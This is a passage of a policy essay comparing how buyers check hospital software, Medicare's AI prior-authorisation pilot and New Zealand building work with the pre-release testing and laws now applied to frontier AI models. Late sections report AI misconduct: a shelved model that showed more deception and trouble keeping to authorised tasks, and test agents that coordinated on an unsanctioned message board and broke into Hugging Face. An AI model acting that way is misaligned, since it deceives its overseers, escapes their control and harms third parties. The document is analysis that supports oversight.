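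The choice of vendor explained only 9.9% of the variation in scores. Each of the nine leading record systems had at least one customer with a perfect score, so all nine could catch the dangerous orders if set up well. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* similarly reports that a product that supplies the warnings inside record systems scored 94% with every feature switched on. Certifying the vendor's product would therefore have missed much of the problem, which Leapfrog could detect because it tested the software as each hospital had installed it.

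### What publishing the scores changed

In 2017 Leapfrog began to label hospitals by fixed cutoffs. Hospitals that caught at least 50% of dangerous orders earned the top label, "Full Demonstration of Safety Standards", and those that caught between 30% and 50% earned a lower one. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety*, used the 50% cutoff as a natural experiment. A hospital that scored 49% is much like one that scored 51%, apart from the label, so a difference in what they did next is probably due to the label.

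Hospitals just below the cutoff improved by 8.4 percentage points more over the following year than those just above it. The margin of error extends from almost zero to nearly 17 points, and a simpler method gave an estimate of 4.7 points. But the effect had the same direction in all 60 versions of the analysis and was statistically significant in 57. The improvement did not come from adding needless warnings.

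The gains were clear only for basic checks, which a hospital can often switch on within a year. Advanced checks are harder to build, and the estimate for them was too uncertain to show an effect. A hospital could earn the top label even if its software missed half of the dangerous orders. Leapfrog can embarrass a hospital with a low score, but it cannot make the hospital fix or replace its software.

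### Self-assessment with the SAFER guides

For functions of a record system other than drug ordering, hospitals have the SAFER guides, checklists that ONC commissioned in 2012 and released in 2014. They cover, for example, how to keep care going when the computers fail and how to make sure staff open the right patient's record.

While the guides were voluntary, Sittig, Salimi and colleagues compared practice at eight health care organisations with 140 of the recommendations in *Adherence to recommended electronic health record safety practices* (2018). The eight fully followed only 25, or 18%. That figure appears to count the recommendations that all eight followed, because the average for each guide was much higher, from 63% for communication between clinicians to 94% for connections between systems. The organisations did worst at monitoring their software, averaging 67%. Eight organisations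 are too few to show how many American hospitals used the guides at all.

In 2022 Medicare began requiring hospitals in its programme for record systems to attest each year whether they had reviewed all nine guides. At first a hospital could answer "no" without a penalty, but from 2024 it had to answer "yes". A false answer could expose the hospital to a False Claims Act case, just as false statements to certifiers exposed record vendors. But Medicare requires only a review, so a hospital that follows few of the recommendations can truthfully answer "yes".

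The requirement did change the guides. Sittig, Flanagan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisions to the Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)* that they merged overlapping recommendations partly because every hospital now had to read them all. Recommendations fell from 147 to 88, while practical examples fell only from 540 to 524. They also dropped a rule against opening several patients' charts at once, after a large randomised trial failed to show that the restriction prevented mix-ups.

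The new version adds advice on AI and a box where a hospital can record that its vendor's software prevents it from following a recommendation. If these answers were collected nationally, they would show which products most often prevent hospitals from following the recommendations. Medicare asks only for the attestation, so the answers stay with the hospital.

### Contracts that put the risk on hospitals

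Hospitals that find a fault may have little recourse against the vendor. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in the medical journal JAMA in 2009 that vendors' contracts commonly contained "hold harmless" clauses, which protected the vendor from claims even if its software had contributed to an injury. Vendors argued that trained clinicians should catch the software's errors before they reach patients. Congress later relied on similar reasoning when it exempted decision support that lets clinicians review the basis of a recommendation.

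Vendors also commonly cap what they will pay for a failure, for example at the past year's fees. If a hospital pays $2 million a year and a software fault costs it $20 million, such a cap limits the vendor's payment to $2 million. In Shavell's formula for liability, the cap replaces the firm's assets, so a rich vendor has as little reason to take care as one too poor to pay more than the cap. A large hospital system may be able to negotiate a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the standard contract or buy from another vendor on similar terms.

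Some contracts also barred hospitals from telling others about faults. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required vendors of certified software to let customers speak about matters such as usability and security. The requirement does not apply to vendors outside the certification programme, so hospitals' ability to check software for one another depends partly on that programme.

### What could replace the model card

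Once ONC's model card requirement ends, hospitals can still ask for the same information in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Contracts can cover more vendors than the rule did, since the rule applied only to those in the certification programme. An ONC official made that point in defence of dropping the rule, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site.

Asking for the information would achieve little on its own. The vendor would have to promise that its answers are true and agree to update them when it changes the model. The hospital would also need the right to leave the contract if the answers are false, and the cap on damages should not apply in that case. Under the cap, a vendor that exaggerated its model's accuracy might owe only a year's fees.

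Hospitals may also have to pay for what used to come with certification. The American Hospital Association warned in its comments that developers might charge extra for security features that certification no longer required. ONC kept the security requirements, but developers could charge for model cards in the same way. *HHS AI Rule Shifts Evaluation Risk to Hospitals* (Yesil 2026) reports that vendors such as Epic have promised to keep providing the cards voluntarily, but does not say where they made the promise. If they keep it, most hospitals will notice the change mainly when they buy from smaller firms.

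The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, could give small hospitals more influence. In September 2025 it issued guidance on the use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and companies that sell AI. The guidance advises hospitals to set up a body to govern AI, assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. CHAI has also published a model card template for any vendor to fill in. The two organisations planned to follow the guidance with detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification for hospitals.

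The Joint Commission has the reach to make such advice matter. Hospitals must pass either a state inspection or an approved accreditor's review to take part in Medicare, and the Joint Commission accredits about 4,000 of them, or 80%, according to Pew's *Hospitals Can Take Key Steps to Improve Safe Use of Digital Systems* (2020). If it made vendor disclosure a condition of accreditation, vendors would face the same demand from most of the market. Voluntary guidance will mostly attract hospitals that already have the staff to follow it. Certification also covers the hospital, not the model, so a well-run committee could still approve a poor tool if the vendor withheld the evidence.

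### Medicare checks its own contractors

Medicare has far more bargaining power than any hospital, and in 2026 it used some of that power on AI vendors. In its pilot of AI-assisted approvals, called WISeR, private firms review requests for more than a dozen procedures in six states. A doctor can ask for approval in advance or treat the patient first and face a review before payment. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that the firms receive a share of the spending they avert, whereas Medicare's ordinary claims contractors are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews.

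WISeR shows how well a powerful buyer can check AI without a certifier, though it is not a case of withdrawn certification. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, wrote safeguards into the contracts. According to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician must review every refusal, and a firm earns nothing for a refusal later overturned. CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of firms that are slow or inaccurate, and can end a contract.

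The pay cuts are a weak deterrent. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained through its lawsuit show that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. A firm that earns full pay on 10,000 justified refusals could add 1,500 doubtful ones that nobody overturns, take the maximum cut, and still earn more, because it would receive the equivalent of 11,500 × 0.9 = 10,350 full payments. CMS's power to withhold all payment or end the contract is a much stronger deterrent, if CMS is willing to use it.

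CMS did act quickly. Between January and March 2026 it sent letters to four of the six firms, which Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, describes:

- Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although its agreement allowed three.
- Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to providers or patients.
- Virtix Health, in Washington, had sent blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of refusals.
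- Innovaccer, in Ohio, had still not opened its online portal after an extension, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed technical problems and a rushed start, and said these had not affected its clinical reviews.

Most of these faults, such as late letters, could be spotted without any knowledge of medicine or AI. Judging whether a refusal was medically right takes a clinician with the patient's file. Only the Virtix letter raised doubts about the decisions themselves. In the EFF records, two firms refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the firm was wrong or doctors were requesting many unsuitable procedures.

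The Texas figures are similarly ambiguous. Nonalgorithmic attributes the rise in approvals from 62% to 84% to clinicians correcting the AI. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62% as the share approved on first submission. If doctors supplied missing documents before the second decision, some of the rise reflects better paperwork rather than AI errors.

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. CMS kept the start date. Automatic approval did not deny anyone care, but the AI in Ohio went into service without the testing that its maker thought it needed. As both the buyer and the sponsor of the pilot, CMS had a reason to launch on time that an independent certifier would not have had.

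Patients suffered from some of the delays. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. A doctor in Ohio reported seeing three patients cry while they waited for answers about spinal procedures. Accounts from Texas were more positive. *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise*, from the state medical association, relays a favourable report, but that report came from the vendor.

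CMS sent its letters privately. The public first saw them on 27 October, when Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released more than 800 pages of records in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. Until then, a hospital or insurer considering one of the four firms could not have learned what Medicare had found.

### Private building certifiers in New Zealand

New Zealand tried to combine private checking with compulsory insurance, and the attempt failed nationwide. The Building Act 1991 replaced detailed local rules with a national code that specified results, such as outside walls that kept out water that could cause damage, and left the method to the builder. The Act also let private certifiers compete with local councils to approve building work. The national Building Industry Authority approved the certifiers and required them to carry insurance, and councils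 had to accept their certificates.

In the 1990s builders put up many houses with a smooth, plaster-like outer skin fixed directly to the timber frame. Water that got in around windows and joints could not drain or dry because there was no gap behind the skin. Many of the houses also lacked the wide eaves that keep rain off a wall. From the middle of the decade, builders increasingly used pine frames without the chemical treatment that resists rot, and the frames decayed inside walls that looked sound.

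In 2002 an inquiry under Don Hunn, a former head of the public service, found failures throughout the industry, from design to inspection. As claims mounted, insurers excluded leaks from certifiers' policies. Certifiers could not work without acceptable cover, so they closed or gave up much of their business. The Building Act 2004 abolished the Authority, introduced licences for builders and designers, and required anyone who approves building work to be accredited. In practice, this returned nearly all approval work to councils.

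PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated for the government in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. Private certifiers were not responsible for all of the damage, since councils had approved many of the leaking houses. The new code, the new materials and the competition between certifiers arrived within a few years of one another, so the total does not show how much harm each one did.

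Owners often sued the council, because many builders had worked through companies that no longer existed, and New Zealand courts can make one liable party pay the whole loss when the others have no money. This was harder for owners whose houses had private certificates, because the 1991 Act protected a council that had relied on one in good faith. The courts also held that the Authority owed these owners no duty of care. If the certifier had closed and its insurer had excluded leaks, the owner had almost nobody left to sue. Owners also had to sue within ten years of the work, and some found the rot too late.

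### Why insurance came too late

An insurer can push a firm to work more safely by charging more for risky work, but only if the insurer recognises the risk while the work is going on. Suppose a certifier approves 1,000 houses a year for NZ$1,000 each, 3% of them leak, and each repair costs NZ$150,000. Repairs to each year's houses would cost NZ$4.5 million, more than four times the certifier's income. An insurer that knew this would charge too much for the certifier to stay in business.

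If the leaks take six years to appear, however, the certifier has no claims until then, so its record looks excellent and its premium stays low. By the time the first claims arrive, it has approved 6,000 houses containing NZ$27 million of damage, and raising the premium cannot make those houses safer.

The usual form of policy made this worse. Professional liability insurance normally covers claims made during the policy year, whenever the work was done. An insurer that expects a type of claim can exclude it at the next renewal, and the exclusion then applies to houses certified years before. Insurers limited their losses this way, and owners lost the cover that the law had meant to provide.

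Insurers could have sent engineers to examine the walls, as CMS could send clinicians to examine refusals. But the claims record gave them no reason to pay for it, and certifiers were using methods that much of the industry accepted. The losses were also linked. Premiums from 99 houses can pay for one that burns down, but a faulty way of building walls produces claims from every region at once.

Certifiers had to carry insurance, but builders, who could have prevented the leaks most cheaply, had no general duty to insure their work. Even well-priced premiums would therefore have affected builders only indirectly. Developers often chose the certifier, and a strict certifier risked losing business to a quicker one. Rogers's proposal to make small device firms buy insurance avoids that problem by insuring the maker. It would still face the same delay with any device whose faults take years to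 appear, as would insurance for new AI systems.

### Which buyers did the work

| Buyer or payer | Expertise | Access to evidence | Bargaining power | Reason to care about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large hospital systems | Often strong | Own patients' results | Some | Partial: lawsuits and reputation |
| Small hospitals | Limited | Too few patients | Little | Partial: lawsuits and reputation |
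| Employers, through Leapfrog | Strong | Tests that hospitals agree to take | Publicity only | They pay for their workers' care |
| Medicare, in WISeR | Available | Broad, under the contracts | Very strong | Mixed: refusals also save it money |
| New Zealand home owners | Usually none | Hidden inside the walls | Little | Very strong: their own homes |

Employers, large hospitals and Medicare all did substantive checking, and each got some sellers or users to improve. Employers did it most efficiently, because one well-designed test served many buyers. But only about 1,800 of the roughly 5,000 American hospitals implied by Pew's figures took Leapfrog's test in 2018, so patients at the others had no comparable score to consult.

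New Zealand's home owners had the most to lose, but they could not see the fault and had usually not chosen the certifier. Small hospitals are better placed because they can use other people's findings if they are published. Leapfrog publishes findings every year, and Michigan's researchers published theirs on Epic's sepsis model.

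## What checks frontier AI models now face before release

Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now face voluntary federal testing in the United States, disclosure laws in a few states and, if they sell in Europe, the EU's rules. The United States has never required certification of these models before release, so there is no withdrawn requirement to study, as there was for hospital beds and antibody tests. The nearest comparisons are a federal reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months and two stricter state proposals that never took effect.

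### The reporting duty that ended in 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, report to the federal government. No known model had reached that threshold at the time. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and how they protected a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

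The developer ran the tests itself, and the order gave no official the power to stop a release because of bad results. Like certification, the order forced companies to produce some evidence and created a dated record of it, but it did not help buyers, who never saw the reports.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. The entry *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the order as defunct.

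The federal government continued to test frontier models. In August 2024 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to let a federal institute test their models. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), its tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026.

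Voluntary practice therefore continued and grew after the legal duty ended. It may be better than the legal duty in one respect, because government staff test the models directly instead of reading a company's account of its own tests. But a developer can decline to sign an agreement, and no law makes CAISI publish what it finds.

### Thirty days of voluntary access

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests and a framework for developers. The tests measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Through the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access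 to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early so they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order binds the agencies but not the developers. Under the order, the framework is voluntary, and one clause bars reading the order as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. A company that takes part may still release its model even if government testers find a serious fault on the last day.

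The 30 days are counted back from the date the developer plans to give the model to its trusted partners, which may be well before public release. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, reports that a draft from May would have allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The FDA, by contrast, gets at least 90 days' notice of a moderate-risk medical device and can refuse to clear it.

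The White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at White House meetings. By their account, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". The 2023 order's threshold was cruder, but companies could work out for themselves whether they had crossed it.

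The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off access, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one of the same ability. The exclusion makes more sense if the most dangerous models are all closed, which depends on open models remaining far enough behind.

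Officials reportedly asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible. This means the government tests nearly the same model that customers will use, but it leaves the developer little time to retrain a model that does badly. By then, the company's own staff may also have been using the model for months.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the August meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement. Smaller laboratories objected to the secrecy, with reason, since a company cannot prepare for rules it does not know. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with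 the administration that month. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses risks damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny. That is plausible for the large American developers, but the pressure is weaker on a foreign developer or on one that expects to fall outside the definition.

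The US government also has powers that do not depend on the framework. In 2026 it placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models and later lifted them. Export controls can deprive a developer of a large part of its market by blocking sales abroad. They are a poor substitute for certification because they restrict who may receive a model but do not require anyone to determine that it is safe for users in the United States.

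On 29 September the administration added a further set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms signed it, agreeing to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering making it binding regulation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms more critically, as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

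### What the states require

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a very large AI model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

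SB 53, which California adopted a year later, relies on disclosure and has been in force since January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

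SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published and forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it sets no safety standard of its own. The state attorney general can therefore enforce promises that were voluntary, much as health-record vendors could be sued under the False Claims Act for false statements to certifiers. A developer can avoid liability for breaking a promise by promising less, and it may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

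The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation. The heavier duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and even a company at that threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

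Illinois has gone furthest with SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Neither California's law nor New York's brings in an outside reviewer. How much the audits add will depend on who picks and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor can test models or only read the developer's records. Because a developer may release several models between audits, they will do more to improve the next release than to stop a bad one.

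### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though free open models are exempt from some of this. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold the United States set in 2023. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

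Developers do this testing themselves and don't need anyone's approval before release. A code of practice from July 2025 asks signatories to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each such model by the time it goes on the market. Meta refused to sign, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

The European system differs from the American ones in what can happen afterwards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue (about eleven days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to judge whether the threat of their use changes what companies release.

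| Rule | What the developer must do | Who examines the model | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Report training plans, security and red-team results | The developer | None |
| US order of 2026 | Nothing, but may offer up to 30 days' access | Government staff, if the developer agrees | None |
| California SB 53, since 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models and incidents | The developer | None |
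| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | The developer | None |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly audits from 2028 | The developer, with an outside auditor of the company | None |
| EU AI Act, since 2025 | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents | The developer, and the AI Office if it chooses | None before release, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |

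Sources: the orders and laws; The Paypers for New York; Morrison Foerster for Illinois.

### What companies promise in their safety frameworks

No American rule sets a minimum standard, so the decision to release a model rests mainly on the developer's own safety framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set in advance. A typical framework names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, describes tests for it, and lists the safeguards the company will add once a model comes close to having it.

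These documents have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and stricter filters because it could not rule out through testing that the model would help someone make such a weapon. A looser policy would have let Anthropic wait for proof that the model was dangerous.

Companies have also loosened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks. It also said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones, but that it would announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced that unilateral promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports.

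Other changes made the checks stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for, and extended some of its safety reviews to models it uses only internally. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Competition explains much of the loosening. If one company pauses while its rivals continue, it loses customers and the public is hardly any safer. Voluntary limits are therefore least reliable when a model is both risky and valuable.

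Companies also miss deadlines that nobody enforces. In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, and published the model card about three weeks later. Under SB 53 a large developer would have to publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an opposing pressure. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This check comes from workers instead of buyers, and it could be effective where a few hundred researchers are in great demand. But the evidence for it is the account of an executive whose company benefits from the comparison, and it can only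 spread practices that job candidates know about.

### A model that failed its maker's tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Reuters reported on 28 September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had dropped the plan. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour follows what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

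OpenAI gave up a planned launch of one of its main products because of its own test results, without an order from any regulator. Supporters of voluntary practice say responsible companies will do this. California law may have given OpenAI a further reason, because releasing the model could have been a violation if the standard it failed was part of OpenAI's published framework.

One cancelled release cannot show how strict the tests are. A company with lenient standards would also reject a model occasionally, and outsiders hear about the model that failed but not about those that barely passed. The standard could also have dropped by the next attempt. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and published safety results for it, but OpenAI had chosen the tests and the passing grade itself.

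By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Both accounts could be true, since a company can stop one bad release and still treat safety work poorly. Robinson's general complaint about culture does not identify a false statement in any report, but it carries some weight because he knew, as readers do not, how the published reports compared with the work behind them.

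### What an outsider can check

Anyone can test a released model by paying to use it. Independent researchers regularly find ways around its safeguards or measure how often it gives false answers, as University of Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis alarm. These tests happen after release and cover only the finished product, with its filters in place. To judge what a thief could do with the weights, a tester needs the version without the filters, which developers seldom share.

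Outsiders see even less of models in use inside the company, and some of the worst incidents have happened there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Even the strictest check at release would have come too late to prevent the attack, which happened during testing.

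METR could establish this because it had access to the agents' records. Amodei wants such access to be permanent. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could compare a published report with the tests behind it, which no outsider can do today. But if the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose its evaluators and end their access, so they may hesitate to publish bad news.

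Public authorities will know more than the public. California's incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish yearly summaries without company names from 2027. CAISI's results and the White House framework are even harder to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the 2026 order, argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Secret government testing would satisfy only part of that demand, because it could warn officials about a dangerous model but would give no information to a hospital or bank choosing between two models.

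Some secrecy about the tests is reasonable. A published test for whether a model can design a pathogen could guide someone who wants to design one, and the record vendors showed how companies can prepare for a test they have seen. A government could still publish which models it has tested, for how long, and whether it asked for changes, without revealing the questions.

### Amodei's proposals

Amodei at first supported disclosure laws rather than licences. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws such as SB 53, partly so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter laws later. Amodei began to support licences after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that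 frontier models pose serious cybersecurity risks.

He would model the new rules on the FAA. A qualified third party would have to test each AI model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only if it posed unacceptable risks in one of those four areas. The tester could be a public agency or a private body that the government licenses and inspects.

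The choice between those two testers matters because a tester may be tempted to go easy on the companies that pay it. New Zealand's private building certifiers and the laboratories that tested health record software both depended on payment from the industries they checked. A licensed AI tester that depended on a few very large customers would face the same temptation unless the government assigned the testers or retested some models itself.

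In September he went further. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that companies must slow down improvements in their models so that work on safety can keep up. Other major developers backed the call, while policymakers could not agree on a response, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. At the end of November he set out five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes:

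- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training, through a defined administrative process.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to build the next one.
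- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The power over internal training is the largest change from the June proposal, which concerned deployment. It addresses the problem that the Hugging Face attack exposed, which is that a model can do harm before any customer has it. It would also be harder to use well than the power to block a release, because the regulator would have to predict what a model will be able to do instead of examining a finished one.

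Anthropic has adopted parts of this voluntarily. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research aimed at improving future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. In his essay, Amodei suggests a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as Anthropic's. A company cannot be expected to accept the full delay alone, and Amodei argues that even if most companies operate safely, one that does not could put the public at risk.

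He opposes stopping AI development altogether. He considers a halt infeasible, thinks it would deny people great benefits, and fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

### The case against licensing

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that the proposals got a chilly reception outside Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", the charge that established companies ask for rules they can afford and their rivals cannot.

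Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms and can discourage new ones from entering. If testing, security and paperwork cost every frontier developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $40 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. There is some evidence of this effect in medical devices, where new firms entered much faster after the FDA lightened its strictest review.

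Thresholds for size or computing power would exempt most small firms, but not a newcomer that wants to compete at the frontier. It would have to pass the same tests as Anthropic with less money and no experience with them. A limit on the whole industry's pace could also benefit the leading companies by keeping them ahead.

Some of the proposals don't fit the charge of self-interest well. A waiting period would most delay the companies with the strongest models, and a power to block training could stop Anthropic's own training. Anthropic would also have to admit evaluators it could not dismiss. Even when a proposal is self-interested, that does not make it a bad rule. American electrical manufacturers, for example, had a commercial interest in independent testing, but the testing may still have protected workers.

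A more basic difficulty with licensing is that a certifier needs a standard to certify against. The FAA can check a wing because engineers know how much load it must carry, but nobody can yet say with similar confidence how much deception in a test makes a model unsafe to release. Amodei himself raises a version of this objection, citing Friedrich Hayek's argument that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. An inadequate test can also do harm by falsely reassuring people, as Newsom warned about SB 1047. Chembio's antibody test, for instance, had FDA authorisation despite its many false positives.

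That argument counts against some forms of licensing more than others. A regulator can test whether a model helps a novice through the steps of making a weapon, or finds flaws in widely used software, and can compare the results with what people manage without it. Measuring whether a model would resist human control is much harder. A licence limited to the better-understood dangers would rest on firmer evidence, but it would leave out resistance to human control, which worries many researchers most.

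Delay also does harm, as the wait for COVID-19 tests showed in early 2020. A model that can find flaws in software can help defenders repair them, but they cannot use it while it is under review. The 2026 order partly addresses this by giving trusted partners early access, and a mandatory system could do the same.

Critics can also object that an official with the power to block a model could use it against a company that has displeased the government. Amodei proposes to limit the grounds for blocking and to require a defined procedure, but this would help only if outsiders could see the decisions and challenge them in court. The objection is more serious because the administration has refused to publish even a voluntary framework.

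The 2026 order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and opponents of regulation argue that American companies would lose their lead over China if rules slowed them down. Amodei's answer is to combine domestic rules with export controls on advanced chips, limits on remote access to data centres, and better protection of model weights. These measures could preserve the lead only if the controls work, and they cannot stop Chinese developers from making progress of their own.

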